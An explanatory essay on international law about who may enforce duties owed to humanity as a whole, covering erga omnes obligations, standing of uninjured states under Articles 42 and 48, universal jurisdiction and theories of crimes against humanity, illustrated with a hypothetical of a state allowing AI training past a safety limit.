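# Who may enforce protections owed to humanity as a whole: standing of outside states and universal jurisdiction

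## Who may complain when international law is broken

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding on one another. There is no world police force, so enforcement falls mostly to the states themselves. For most of the history of international law, a breach concerned only the state that broke the rule and the state harmed by it. That arrangement works badly for a rule meant to protect everyone. A government that sets out to destroy a minority within its own borders may not cause any other state a loss to complain of. The same is true of an act that puts all of humanity at some risk but has not yet hurt anyone.

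Courts can enforce protections owed to humanity as a whole in two main ways. A state that was not itself harmed can bring a claim against the state that broke the rule, or a criminal court can try the individuals responsible. In November 2026, The Gambia, a West African state that had no part in the conflict in Myanmar, won a claim of the first kind. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority, as ABC News reported in *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). How far either method reaches beyond genocide depends on a few concepts that lawyers distinguish but public debate tends to confuse.

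### Where duties come from

A state breaks international law only by breaching a duty, and most duties come from treaties or custom. Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945, Centre for International Law text) lists these first among the sources that judges apply, followed by general principles of law. Judges use earlier judgments and scholarly writing only to help work out what the rules are.

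A treaty binds only the states that join it. Custom, which the Statute calls "a general practice accepted as law", arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they think the law requires it, not out of habit or courtesy. It binds even states that never signed anything, with a narrow exception for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. A rule can belong to both sources, as the ban on genocide does, being in the 1948 Genocide Convention and also custom. A formal promise by one government to another can bind too. A company's public pledge is not a treaty, a custom or a promise of this kind, and neither is an ordinary law passed by one country's parliament.

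A separate set of rules governs what happens after a breach. The standard text is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its Articles are not a treaty, but courts cite them constantly and treat many of them as statements of custom. The Commission distinguished primary rules, which create duties, from secondary rules, which cover breach and its consequences, and it wrote down only the secondary ones. The Articles therefore contain no ban on genocide and no limit on any technology. They apply once someone has identified a duty elsewhere in international law.

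Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be a failure to act. The state must then stop the conduct and repair the harm.

As a general rule, the International Law Commission attributes to a state only the acts of its government organs and of people acting under their direction, instigation or control. When a private company carries out a dangerous activity, its conduct is not the state's merely because the company has its registered office there. But the state may still be responsible for its own failure to prevent what the company did. The Commission gives the example of a crowd of private citizens storming an embassy. The receiving state is not responsible for the storming itself, but it is responsible if it failed to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control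 of it.

An older case supports the same conclusion. In 1923, assassins in Greece killed several members of an international commission marking the border with Albania. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it failed to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and catch the criminals. Lawyers now call this kind of duty to make reasonable efforts "due diligence", and a state can meet it even if the harm still occurs.

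### The traditional rule

The classic rule is that "only the party to whom an international obligation is due" can bring a claim for its breach, as the International Court of Justice stated in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949).

The UN General Assembly had asked whether the United Nations, a new kind of claimant and not a state, could claim compensation from a government responsible for harm to UN staff on duty. The judges said that it could. This did not loosen the traditional rule, because a government that fails to protect UN staff breaks a duty it owes to the organisation itself. The organisation is therefore claiming for a breach of its own rights.

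The rule rests on a view of international law as a web of two-way relationships. In the purest version of this view, set out by the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, a wrongful act creates a bond between exactly two states, one that must make reparation and one that has the right to demand it. Even treaties with many members often work this way in practice. Nearly every state has joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but a government that fails to guard the French embassy violates a right that belongs to France. The Commission's commentary describes such treaties with a borrowed phrase, "bundles of bilateral relations".

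It makes sense that only the state holding a right may complain of its breach. That state can then press the matter, settle it or let it drop, and outsiders cannot start a dispute on its behalf. But the rule is a problem when no state holds the right individually. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice took a first step away from treating duties as owed only between pairs of states, by recognising duties towards the international community as a whole. Article 48 of the Articles on State Responsibility now allows an *uninjured state*, one with no injury of its own, to invoke such duties.

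The *injured state* still comes first, and Article 42 defines it rather narrowly. A state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, as one party to a two-state treaty owes performance to the other. It is also injured if the duty was owed to a group of states, or to all states, and the breach specially affects it, as when pollution of the high seas washes up on one country's beaches. Finally, a state is injured by the breach of a duty that makes sense only if everybody keeps it, where one state's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, since each party gives up its weapons on the understanding that the others will too. If one of them secretly rearms, every other party counts as an injured state and does not need to show damage.

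Any state may criticise another for breaking the law without a special entitlement. Under the International Law Commission's scheme, a state needs an entitlement to *invoke responsibility*, which means taking a more formal step such as demanding compensation, filing a case or taking countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful, aimed at making the wrongdoer comply). The distinction was once less firm. In 1949 the International Court of Justice listed protest among the ordinary methods of bringing an international claim, along with requests for an enquiry, negotiation and litigation. On the later, narrower view, a protest by itself commits a state to very little and requires no entitlement.

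States can also decide by treaty who may sue. The Treaty of Versailles did this for the Kiel Canal, and four states sued Germany in 1923 after it refused passage to the steamship *Wimbledon*. At least one of the four, Japan, had no particular interest in the voyage. The case came long before anyone had a general theory of claims by uninjured states.

### Duty, standing and jurisdiction

A state that brings a claim in court must show that the duty exists, that it is entitled to bring a claim when that duty is breached (*standing*), and that the court has power over the defendant (*jurisdiction*). Proving one of these does not prove the others.

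The International Court of Justice can decide a case only between states that have agreed to its jurisdiction. Its Statute excludes companies, individuals, campaign groups and even the United Nations as parties, although the 1949 opinion allowed the UN to bring claims by other means. States may agree for a single dispute or through a *compromissory clause*, an article in a treaty that lets a party take disputes about that treaty to a named court. A state may also file a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has done the same, and it may attach conditions.

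Sudan's case against the United Arab Emirates failed on jurisdiction alone. Sudan filed it on 5 March 2025, alleging, as the Oxford Human Rights Hub recounts in *A Manifest Lack of Justice*, that the Emirates had violated the Genocide Convention by supporting acts of a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, against the Masalit people of West Darfur. The Convention bound the Emirates, but on joining it they had entered a reservation opting out of Article IX, the clause that sends disputes to the Court. The case did not fail over Sudan's standing to complain about attacks on its own territory.

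Two months after the filing, the judges refused Sudan's request for urgent orders by fourteen votes to two and struck out the case by nine votes to seven. The International Court of Justice's press release *The Court rejects Sudan's Request for the indication of provisional measures* (2025) records their reminder of the "fundamental distinction" between accepting the Court's jurisdiction and complying with the law. The Emirates must still obey the Convention and remain responsible for any breach of it, but the Court did not rule on whether a breach occurred.

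The same holds for duties owed to all states, which lawyers call obligations *erga omnes* (Latin for "towards everyone"). In 1995, in Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor, the International Court of Justice described the *erga omnes* character of a norm and the rule of consent to jurisdiction as "two different things". There may therefore be no court with jurisdiction over a breach, even when the duty is owed to all states.

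Myanmar, defending itself against The Gambia, argued that a state could be entitled to invoke another state's responsibility without having standing to pursue a claim in court. Chen (2026) notes in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change for the Identification* that the Court rejected this distinction in 2022, partly because filing a case is itself a way of invoking responsibility. This seems right, because if uninjured states could not use their Article 48 entitlement in court, it would be worth little more than the freedom to protest, which they already have.

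Even when a claimant wins, the judgment is binding under the Statute only on the parties and only in that case. The Court cannot enforce its judgments, so a state that ignores one faces, at most, pressure from other governments and action by the UN Security Council. The Court can also give an advisory opinion when an authorised UN body asks for one. This procedure has no defendant whose consent is needed, but the opinion is not binding.

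### Responsible states and guilty people

Everything so far concerns states. The International Court of Justice does not convict anyone of a crime. When it found against Myanmar, it decided what Myanmar had done as a state and what it now owed. *Myanmar* (Velez, 2026), a statement for the International Commission of Jurists, a campaigning organisation, explains that the Court determines the responsibility of states, while national courts and international ones such as the International Criminal Court decide whether individuals are criminally liable. The International Court of Justice can also order a state to pursue individuals, and its orders to Myanmar included investigating and prosecuting the perpetrators.

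The idea that international law can punish a person directly is fairly recent. It took hold with the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War. The International Law Commission treats individual liability as distinct from state responsibility, and neither cancels the other. A government that jails the officers who carried out its policy is still responsible for that policy, and the officers cannot avoid liability on the ground that they acted for the government.

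In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights reviewed the convictions of former East German leaders over killings at the border with the West. The judges observed that East Germany would be responsible for those acts under international law if it still existed. The court still had to establish whether the leaders themselves had been criminally responsible at the time.

Unlike a state with a complaint, a prosecutor hardly faces the question of standing in the sense described above, because she does not claim for a wrong done to her country. She needs a crime that the law already defined when the accused acted, a person whose conduct and state of mind fit the definition, and a court with jurisdiction. National courts normally have jurisdiction because the crime took place on their state's territory, the accused or the victim was a national, or the act threatened the state's security. *Universal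 jurisdiction* is the power to try a crime with none of those links. The International Criminal Court can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and it can try only individuals, not companies.

### An example: training past a safety limit

Suppose a company plans to train an AI system beyond a safety limit that governments have described as a protection for all of humanity. The host state, where the training takes place, knows of the plan and allows it. The company finishes the training, which causes no detectable harm.

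A distant state has suffered no loss and none of its citizens worked on the system, but it objects that the host state has risked everyone's safety, including that of its own people. In a third country, equally unconnected to the project, a prosecutor considers charging the company's executives and the officials who approved the project without much scrutiny.

The distant state's lawyers would first have to show that the limit is law. It could be law because it is in a treaty that both states have joined, or because enough governments have followed it, believing the law required them to, to make it custom. A declaration that only sounded like law would not be enough. The lawyers would then have to show what the limit required of the host state, given that a private company did the training. A flat ban on letting anyone exceed the limit is much easier to breach than a duty to make reasonable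 efforts to prevent it.

The distant state might argue that the limit resembles a disarmament treaty, so that one state's breach injures every other party. Or it might concede that it has not been injured and bring a claim on behalf of all. The law may not allow either argument for a risk that has not come about, and the host state may never have agreed to let a court decide such a dispute. If it has agreed, the judges would still have to decide what they could order once the training is over and what would count as proof that the danger was real.

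The prosecutor faces different questions. She must first ask whether any existing crime covers exposing everyone to a danger when nobody has died and the accused wished no one harm. If one does, she must ask whether her country's courts may try foreigners for something they did abroad that had no particular victim, and whether the officials among them could claim immunity.

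## What it means to injure humanity as a whole

A state that sues over a danger to everyone does so in the name of humanity, a word lawyers use in at least four senses. It can mean all the people now alive, or the species, which includes people not yet born. It can also mean the quality of being human, which a torturer attacks in a single victim. Diplomats sometimes use it loosely to mean the community of states, because international law has no other assembly of the world's people.

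The phrase "crimes against humanity" combines two of these senses, which *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity* (Luban, 2004) calls *humankind*, all human beings taken together, and *humanness*, the quality of being human. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, chose the phrase after consulting the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht, and they deliberately left no record of their reasons. The Nuremberg Charter lists the new crime alongside "crimes against peace". Peace is a value that aggressors attack, so by analogy humanity would also be a value, which suggests humanness. But people also use the phrase to mean that the whole world is an injured party.

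An act can fit one meaning and not the other. All people arguably share an interest in preventing grave environmental destruction, as Luban notes, but what it damages is not strictly human. An especially sadistic murder may degrade the victim's humanity without involving the interests of all people.

In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments called the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind" and vested the rights to its minerals in "mankind as a whole", making humanity an owner rather than a victim. An organisation of states manages the property, but "mankind" most naturally means the species here, because a heritage passes from one generation to the next. In the 1992 climate convention, governments used a weaker phrase, calling climate change a "common concern of humankind". They also wrote of protecting "present and future generations", so they too seem to have meant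 the species. The phrase "common concern" gives outsiders a reason to take an interest in what a state burns at home, but it doesn't create property or define a crime, and it leaves open who has wronged whom.

### From an injury to a right to complain

The case for letting outside states enforce protections of this kind comes down to a short argument:

1. Some acts wrong humanity as a whole.
2. Each state may speak for humanity.
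3. Whoever may speak for the wronged party may demand compliance with the duty.
4. Therefore every state has standing to complain of those acts.

Premise 3 is the least troublesome. A guardian may insist that other people keep their duties to a child without showing any loss of their own. Similarly, in ordinary criminal law, if one person punches another, the victim can sue and then settle, but the state may still prosecute because the community has its own interest in punishing assault. Luban uses this comparison to explain how humanity's interest could differ from that of the immediate victims. If it does, a wrongdoer who has settled with the victims is still answerable to everyone else.

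The argument works only if "humanity" means the same thing throughout, and it is most likely to fail on this point. Premise 1 is most plausible if "humanity" means people, but premise 2 is most plausible if it means the community of states, since each state is at least a member of that community.

Luban finds the same equivocation in Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who reported on Israel's trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of European Jews to the death camps. In the epilogue to *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt argued that a Jewish court could properly judge the crime insofar as its victims were Jews. But she thought that only an international court could properly judge it insofar as it was also a crime against humanity. Luban objects that governments create international tribunals, so a tribunal represents the society of states. Humanity is not a political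 community, cannot pass laws, and has never appointed anyone to act for it.

Premise 2 therefore needs its own defence, which must explain how a government comes to speak for billions of people who never chose it. Premise 1 can at least avoid the trap if it is about people from the start. Even then, it could mean either that someone has wronged a single entity, humanity, or that someone has wronged every person.

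### Why a crime might concern everyone

The philosophers who have written most about this were trying to justify punishing individuals rather than to justify claims between states. But they all had to explain why a crime committed inside one country is a legitimate concern of outsiders, and premise 1 needs the same explanation.

Arendt answered this question by distinguishing three Nazi policies. Legal discrimination against German Jews was a crime within one nation because it violated the rights of that nation's own citizens. Forced emigration was an offence against other nations because the people Germany expelled arrived at their borders. Extermination was a new kind of crime. It attacked "human diversity as such", and Arendt thought that without diversity the word "humanity" would have no meaning. The murderers killed Jews but violated the order of mankind, much as a community prosecutes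 an ordinary murderer for breaking its law and not only for depriving a family of its father.

The appeal to human diversity explains why genocide seems worse than the sum of its killings, but it is less clear that diversity is what makes people human. If genocide left the world with fewer peoples, that world would be poorer and the result of mass murder, but its inhabitants would be no less human.

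Luban explains the injury to humanity through an interest that everyone has, regardless of conscience. Human beings cannot live outside organised groups, and organised groups can destroy them. He calls a crime against humanity "politics gone cancerous", meaning that a government, or a body like one, turns its power against people it should protect. He doubts the usual answer, that such crimes offend the conscience of mankind, because hundreds of thousands of more or less ordinary people took part in the massacres of the twentieth century, apparently with few qualms, and they belong to mankind too.

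Almost every country contains several ethnic and religious groups, so nearly everyone has neighbours who could turn on them for an affiliation they cannot change. Modern administration has also made such killing easier. The murderers in Rwanda in 1994 used machetes and clubs, but they also relied on identity cards that recorded ethnicity and on a central radio station. Luban says that the interest in stopping such crimes belongs to individual human beings, not to a collective entity called humanity. He also rejects any minimum number of victims, and thinks that a systematic attack may qualify even if it harms only one person.

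Luban's theory gives outsiders a good reason to act against these crimes without having to explain how a collective can be injured. It is more doubtful whether he shows that the crimes wrong everyone, as premise 1 requires, because people can have an interest in suppressing a crime without being its victims. Everyone in a city has an interest in suppressing burglary, but a burglar wrongs the householder, not the whole population.

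Larry May tried to show this in *Crimes Against Humanity* (2005). He used two principles to justify outside interference in matters that normally belong to a sovereign state. Under his security principle, a state that attacks its own people's safety, or fails to secure it, loses its right to keep outsiders away. This removes an obstacle to interference, but it does not explain why an international court in particular should try the offenders. May therefore added the international harm principle, which requires that the crime harm humanity and be group-based in one of two ways. Either the attackers choose victims for their group membership, or the attackers act for a state or similar body or try to advance its plans.

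An attack on one group plainly harms that group, but showing that it harms everyone else takes a further argument. Renzo (2010), in *A Criticism of the International Harm Principle*, argues that May cannot supply one. If "harm to humanity" means bad consequences for the world, such as a threat to international peace, then some crimes with no group element would also qualify. Renzo's example is an attack on small tribes by people who have no state backing and do not choose their victims for their affiliation. May accepts that international courts can try such crimes, but he does not want to call them crimes against humanity.

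Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman do without the idea of harm to humanity. In "A Defense of International Criminal Law" (2004), they argue that something like May's security principle is sufficient on its own. According to Renzo's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law* (2012), they hold that everyone has a duty to prevent and punish human rights abuses, and that an international court may in principle deal with any serious abuse that the home state will not or cannot prosecute. Practical reasons and respect for sovereignty limit such courts to widespread or systematic abuses. Altman later published an article called "The Persistent Fiction of Harm to Humanity".

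If they are right, the case for letting outsiders punish atrocities does not need premise 1. But a state seeking standing gains only permission to step in where the home state has failed its people. The argument does not give that state a complaint of its own, or show that anyone owed a duty to it or to those it speaks for.

Renzo agrees with Altman and Wellman that harm to humanity is the wrong test, but agrees with May that these crimes concern all of humanity. He replaces harm with accountability, an idea he takes from the philosopher of criminal law Antony Duff. People answer to different groups for different things. A lecturer answers to students, the faculty and the taxpayers who fund the university for giving bad lectures, but he answers to his family, not his department, for neglecting his sick parents. Renzo argues that some duties come with being human. The duty not to steal depends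 on a system of property, but the duties not to murder, rape or torture would exist without any government, and those who breach them answer to all human beings.

Renzo argues that any violation of a *basic* human right, one that protects the conditions of a minimally decent life, treats the victim as if she were not human and so counts as a crime against humanity, even if it is not part of an attack on a group. He accepts that a single rape on a Saturday night in London qualifies. He grants that current law is different, and he would let national courts act first. But if they fail to prosecute, another country's courts could in principle do so.

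This theory is the most promising for the argument about standing because it shows how an act can wrong everyone without leaving everyone worse off. It is also the most likely to prove too much, since it seems to make every unpunished murder a matter for every state. It also depends on there being a community of human beings to whom people can answer. In *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani*, a response to Luban, Duff (2018) concedes that the identity of this community, and of the "we" who belong to it, is problematic.

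### Persecution, indiscriminate killing, extinction and risk

These philosophers built their theories for atrocities like those of the Nazis, so how the theories apply to extinction, or to a risk of it, has to be inferred from the reasons they gave. Altman and Wellman are not in the table because they reject its question.

| Is it an injury to humanity? | Arendt | Luban | May | Renzo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
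| Persecution of one group | Only if the aim is to eliminate the group | Yes, once it includes crimes like murder | Yes | Yes, in each violation of a basic right |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | Yes, if those in power kill people under their control | Yes, if the killers act for a state or similar body | Yes, in each killing |
| Painless extinction | Probably | Everyone is a victim, but the crime fits only if a political body commits it | Probably | Yes, once for each person killed |
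| A small risk of extinction that does not materialise | No | Everyone has an interest in preventing it, but it is not a crime against humanity | Doubtful | Only if people have a basic right not to be put at risk |

Suppose a government drives a minority from its homes and murders those who stay. Arendt, Luban and Renzo agree that this is partly the business of outsiders, but disagree over which part of it is humanity's concern. Arendt thinks the expulsion alone is an offence against neighbouring states, and that the government injures humanity when it tries to make the minority disappear from the earth. Luban would include persecution that stops short of this, but not discriminatory laws on their own, because then most of the world would be guilty of crimes against humanity. Renzo thinks the group is not essential to the wrong, though an organised attack may deserve heavier punishment.

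Arendt's reason does not apply when the killers do not care who dies, because they are not trying to rid the world of any kind of person. Renzo put the bombing of Hiroshima to May as such a case. May answers that a crime can be group-based through its perpetrators, and that the bombing was the act of a state. This answer covers Hiroshima, but it makes the verdict depend on whom the killers act for. A private sect that killed the same number of people at random would satisfy neither half of May's test.

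Luban reaches a similar result by a different argument. Victims qualify if their attackers treat them as members of a population rather than as individuals, so victims of random killing qualify. But he would exclude most terrorism, because terrorists do not usually govern the people they attack. That exclusion makes sense in a theory about the abuse of political power, but it is odd in a theory of what injures humanity, since the victims and their deaths could be exactly the same whether a government or terrorists killed them.

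In the third case, someone releases an agent that kills every human being at once, asleep and without pain. If anything injures humanity, this does. The lack of pain makes little difference, because even painless murder violates the right to life. Arendt's theory fits imperfectly, since the killer does not single out any people for destruction. But killing everyone also destroys human diversity, and she condemned Eichmann for acting as though he could decide who should inhabit the world. On Luban's theory, all humankind clearly has an interest in preventing such an act, but politics has turned on the people it should protect only if a state or a similar body carried it out.

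May suggested to Renzo that even an isolated crime might count as group-based, because it targets the group of humanity. Renzo replied that an ordinary murder is not part of any attack on that group. He is surely right about ordinary murder, but deliberate extinction is an attack on humanity as a group, so it could meet May's requirement that the crime be group-based.

Renzo himself can count killing everyone alive only as some eight billion separate wrongs, each the same in kind as one murder. Many people will feel that this leaves out everyone who would have lived later, but those people never come to exist, so it is hard to say that the killer violated their rights. If everyone alive instead freely decided to have no children, the species would still end, but nobody would have attacked anyone. A person who still sees a wrong there must believe that the species itself can be wronged, apart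 from any of its members. None of these theories gives a reason to think so. The treaty language about future generations does not establish it either, since a state can have a duty to take future people into account without their being able to hold a right against it.

The last case is the hardest and the closest to the example of the company that trains past a safety limit. A laboratory runs an experiment with a one in ten thousand chance of killing everybody. The experiment goes well, nobody dies, and nobody outside the laboratory hears of it. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll was 800,000 deaths.

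Arendt's theory does not cover this experiment, because nobody was trying to eliminate anyone. Under May's theory, the answer depends on whether a risk is itself a harm, which philosophers dispute. Renzo points out that May could avoid that dispute, since people who base domestic criminal law on preventing harm usually allow it to punish dangerous acts as well as harmful ones. That would justify banning the experiment, but it would not show that an experiment that ended safely had injured humanity. The laboratory would also still have to meet May's group requirement.

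Luban's reasoning is more useful than his definition. He describes an interest in not living under a certain kind of threat, an interest that everyone shares before any killing starts. He also allows that a shared interest may justify making environmental destruction an international crime, even though humanness is not the value at stake. The same could be true of extinction risk. That would make all humankind an interested party in the experiment without stretching the term "crime against humanity" to cover it.

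On Renzo's theory, the lack of damage does not matter in itself, because people can be accountable for a wrong that left nobody worse off. But it is hard to identify a wrong here, because basic rights protect the conditions of a minimally decent life, and someone who never learns of a one in ten thousand risk has a life just as decent as before. Some philosophers, including John Oberdiek, defend a separate right not to be put at risk. If there is such a right and it counts as basic, the laboratory has violated that right for each of the world's eight billion people.

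Even then, the reasons for taking the risk would matter. Renzo distinguishes violating a right from infringing it with moral justification, and only a violation denies the victim's humanity. A government that took the same risk to deflect an asteroid might have wronged nobody, while a laboratory that took it for profit would have a much weaker defence.

So premise 1 holds for extinction if "humanity as a whole" means every living person. For a risk that never causes harm, the premise depends on either a contested moral right or a legal duty not to create the risk. States can create such a duty by agreement, and exposing people to the danger would then breach it even if nobody was harmed.

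## Obligations owed to every state

The law on standing treats certain duties as owed to every state, so that each state can complain of a breach in its own name. This mostly avoids the claim that any government speaks for humanity, which none has a mandate to do. The International Court of Justice introduced the idea of duties owed to every state in 1970, only four years after it refused to let two African states sue over the treatment of people who were not their citizens.

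### From South West Africa to Barcelona Traction

After the First World War, the League of Nations entrusted South Africa with governing South West Africa, now Namibia, for the benefit of its inhabitants. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued South Africa in 1960, complaining among other things that it had imposed apartheid on the territory. Neither had suffered any loss itself. The Court let the case go ahead in 1962 because League members had "a legal right or interest" in how South Africa treated the inhabitants (Urs, 2021, *Obligations Erga Omnes and the Question of Standing*).

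In its 1966 *South West Africa* judgment, the Court dismissed the case after all. The judges split evenly, so the President's casting vote decided it. The majority held that South Africa had owed these duties to the League as an institution, which no longer existed, and not to its individual members. A clause in the mandate let members take disputes to court, but the majority read it as a way to enforce rights they already had, not as a source of new ones.

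Ethiopia and Liberia argued that, on this view, nobody could enforce the mandate. The majority replied that rights "cannot be presumed to exist merely because it might seem desirable". They also refused to recognise an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that any member of a community may bring to defend a public interest, calling it "not known to international law" as it then stood. But they accepted that a state that had suffered no injury could still have a right to complain if a text or rule of law clearly gave it one.

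Lawyers heavily criticised the judgment, and in 1970 the Court said something very different in an unrelated dispute, *Barcelona Traction*. Belgium sued Spain over the losses of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, and lost because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. In reaching that result, the judges contrasted a state's duties about the treatment of another state's nationals with its duties "towards the international community as a whole", which they called obligations *erga omnes* (paragraphs 33 and 34).

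The Court set these duties apart because they are by their nature "the concern of all States" and because the rights involved are so important that every state has a legal interest in protecting them. Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the rules on basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. Racial discrimination had been central to the case that Ethiopia and Liberia lost in 1966, and many lawyers read the passage as an attempt to correct that judgment.

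If so, the correction was incomplete. Belgium's claim did not depend on the passage, and the judges didn't say that any state could go to court over these duties. In paragraph 91 they observed that worldwide human rights treaties do not let states protect victims regardless of nationality. Read strictly, this would leave every state with a legal interest that it usually could not enforce. Urs prefers readings that keep the earlier passage effective, but Judge de Castro, dissenting in a 1974 case about French nuclear tests, thought that passage should be taken with a grain of salt. In a 2012 case about torture, the Court for the first time relied on a shared legal interest of this kind to let a state sue without showing any injury.

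### Three overlapping categories

An *obligation erga omnes* is a duty under general international law that a state owes to the international community as a whole. An *obligation erga omnes partes* is a treaty duty that each party owes to all the others to protect a common interest. A state outside the treaty does not owe the duty and cannot use the treaty to complain of a breach. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, contrast both kinds with bilateral duties, which protect the separate interests of two states.

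A *peremptory norm*, also called *jus cogens*, is a rule from which states may not depart, even by agreement. A treaty that conflicts with one is void. Whether a duty is *erga omnes* is a separate question, about who has a legal interest in its performance.

The law on torture shows how the three categories differ. The ban on torture belongs to all of them. Two governments cannot validly agree to torture each other's prisoners, every state has a legal interest in the ban, and the parties to the Convention against Torture also owe it to one another by treaty. The Convention also requires a party to open a preliminary inquiry when someone suspected of torture is found on its territory. In 2012 the Court held that this duty is owed *erga omnes partes*. It did not call the duty peremptory or decide whether a state outside the Convention owes anyone such an inquiry.

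A duty can also be owed to all states without being peremptory. The International Law Commission's usual examples are certain rules about spaces that belong to no state, such as the regime that makes the deep seabed a common heritage. Some scholars disagree, including the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought the two categories coincide exactly. The Court's 1970 examples lend that view some support because each is also peremptory. But in 2022 the Commission concluded that every peremptory norm creates duties owed to all states, and noted a widely held view that not every such duty comes from a peremptory norm. Asada, a Japanese member of the Commission, sets out this history in a proposal for further study, *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*.

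If Cassese is right that only peremptory norms create duties owed to all, a state objecting to a global danger would have to show that the rule against it is so fundamental that no treaty can change it. Few rules about pollution or dangerous technology could meet that standard.

### What Articles 42 and 48 allow

The International Law Commission's 1996 draft included a category of "international crimes" committed by states and treated every other state as injured by such a crime. The Commission later dropped the category, and its final 2001 text distinguished injured from uninjured states, setting out their entitlements to complain in two separate articles.

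| Clause | To whom the wrongdoer owed the duty | Who may invoke responsibility | What that state may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42(a) | One state individually | That state | An end to the breach, assurances that it will not recur, and reparation for itself |
| 42(b)(i) | A group of states, or all states | A state that the breach specially affects | The same |
| 42(b)(ii) | A group of states, or all states | Every other state in that group, or every other state, if the breach radically changes their position as to further performance | The same |
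| 48(1)(a) | A group of states, to protect a collective interest | Any other member of the group | An end to the breach, assurances that it will not recur, and reparation for the injured state or the beneficiaries |
| 48(1)(b) | The international community as a whole | Any other state | The same as under 48(1)(a) |

Article 42(b)(i) helps only a state that the breach specially affects, meaning one it sets apart from other states. No state meets this test when a danger falls equally on all of them, so the clause becomes less useful as the threat becomes more universal.

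Article 48(1)(a) covers obligations *erga omnes partes*, and 48(1)(b) covers obligations *erga omnes*, although the International Law Commission avoided both Latin terms. The first clause applies only if the treaty promotes an interest beyond the parties' individual interests, however many states have signed it.

Under Article 48(2), an uninjured state can demand in its own name that a breach stop and not recur, but it can claim reparation only on behalf of others. The Commission admitted that the power to claim reparation was partly a new development and did not just reflect existing state practice. It included the power because a government that had injured no particular state could otherwise end its breach and owe nothing for the past. The Court adopted the rule in its 2025 opinion on climate change but, as Jackson and Paddeu note, cited no state practice in support.

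An injured state may also take countermeasures. The Commission deliberately left open in Article 54 whether an uninjured state may do so.

### Whether every state is injured

Lawyers call the duties in Article 42(b)(ii) *interdependent obligations*. These duties make sense only if every state bound by them keeps them. Disarmament is one example, and a fishing ban can be another. Suppose ten states stop fishing a depleted stock so it can recover, and one of them secretly catches most of the remaining fish. The other nine have gained nothing from their restraint and have little reason to continue. Each is injured, even if it never meant to fish there again.

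The clause requires the breach to change the other states' position "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". A breach can be grave, and can even harm everyone, without doing that. If one government commits genocide, for example, the others have as much reason as before to refrain from it.

The boundary between this clause and Article 48 is unclear. In its commentary, the Commission gave treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones as an example under both articles, even though Article 48 is for states "other than an injured State". Some scholars think this was a mistake. Others, including Asada, think a disarmament duty can belong to both categories. James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, had explained the overlap by treating interdependent obligations as a special type of obligation *erga omnes partes*. In his view, the treaty protects a collective interest,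 but a breach undermines the other parties so badly that the law should treat each of them as individually injured.

Urs (2025), in *Open the Floodgates*, raises a similar possibility for the global commons (shared spaces such as the atmosphere and the high seas). In its climate opinion, the Court discussed claims by uninjured states but did not mention interdependent obligations. Urs finds it "not at all obvious" why certain breaches of duties to protect the commons could not injure every state to which those duties are owed. If they can, each of those states could claim as an injured state instead of relying on Article 48, with the right to reparation for itself and to countermeasures.

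This is most persuasive when one country's breach can make everyone else's compliance pointless, as in the fishing example. Greenhouse gases are a harder case because cuts by other countries still reduce warming when one country exceeds its limit. The excess makes those cuts less effective but seldom pointless, and the clause requires a *radical* change. A breach large enough to push the climate past an irreversible threshold might qualify.

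Fernandez (2025) goes further and argues that the states covered by both articles are injured, so the two articles should be reunited. This argument has some logic. Under Article 42(a), a state that is owed a duty individually counts as injured without having to prove any loss, because the breach violates its right to performance. If a duty is owed to every state, it is natural to say that its breach violates a right of every state.

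But without the Commission's distinction between injured and uninjured states, more than 190 governments could each demand reparation for themselves and take countermeasures over the same breach. The distinction reserves the strongest remedies for the states with the most at stake, and that seems a sufficient reason to keep it, even if the word "uninjured" is misleading. Abolishing it also wouldn't remove the more basic requirement that a claimant, whether or not it calls itself injured, show that the duty was owed to it, either individually or as one of a group or of all states.

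### How to tell which duties qualify

Neither the Court nor the Commission has laid down a test. International courts have so far recognised duties owed to all states, or to all parties to a treaty, in the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination and torture. They have added respect for self-determination, some rules of humanitarian and human rights law and, since 2025, duties to protect the climate from emissions. Three criteria appear in the Court's reasoning or in scholars' attempts to explain it:

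- **Common interest.** All the states concerned have an interest in compliance.
- **Importance.** The duty protects rights of particular weight.
- **Structure.** A state cannot perform the duty towards one state at a time, as it can when it protects a particular country's embassy.

The ban on genocide satisfies all three conditions. States share an interest in suppressing genocide, and the ban protects the existence of human groups. A government that complies with the ban also performs its duty towards every state at once, since it could not comply towards Brazil while violating the ban towards Chad.

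The duty to send periodic reports to the UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention, is a doubtful case. If a party stopped reporting, two of the three criteria would support letting any other party sue. The first is met because all the parties have an interest in a working treaty. The structural criterion is met because the reports go to the Committee, so a missing report harms no particular state. The remaining criterion is not met, because a late report does not violate anyone's right not to be tortured. Scholars who have considered reporting duties generally exclude them.

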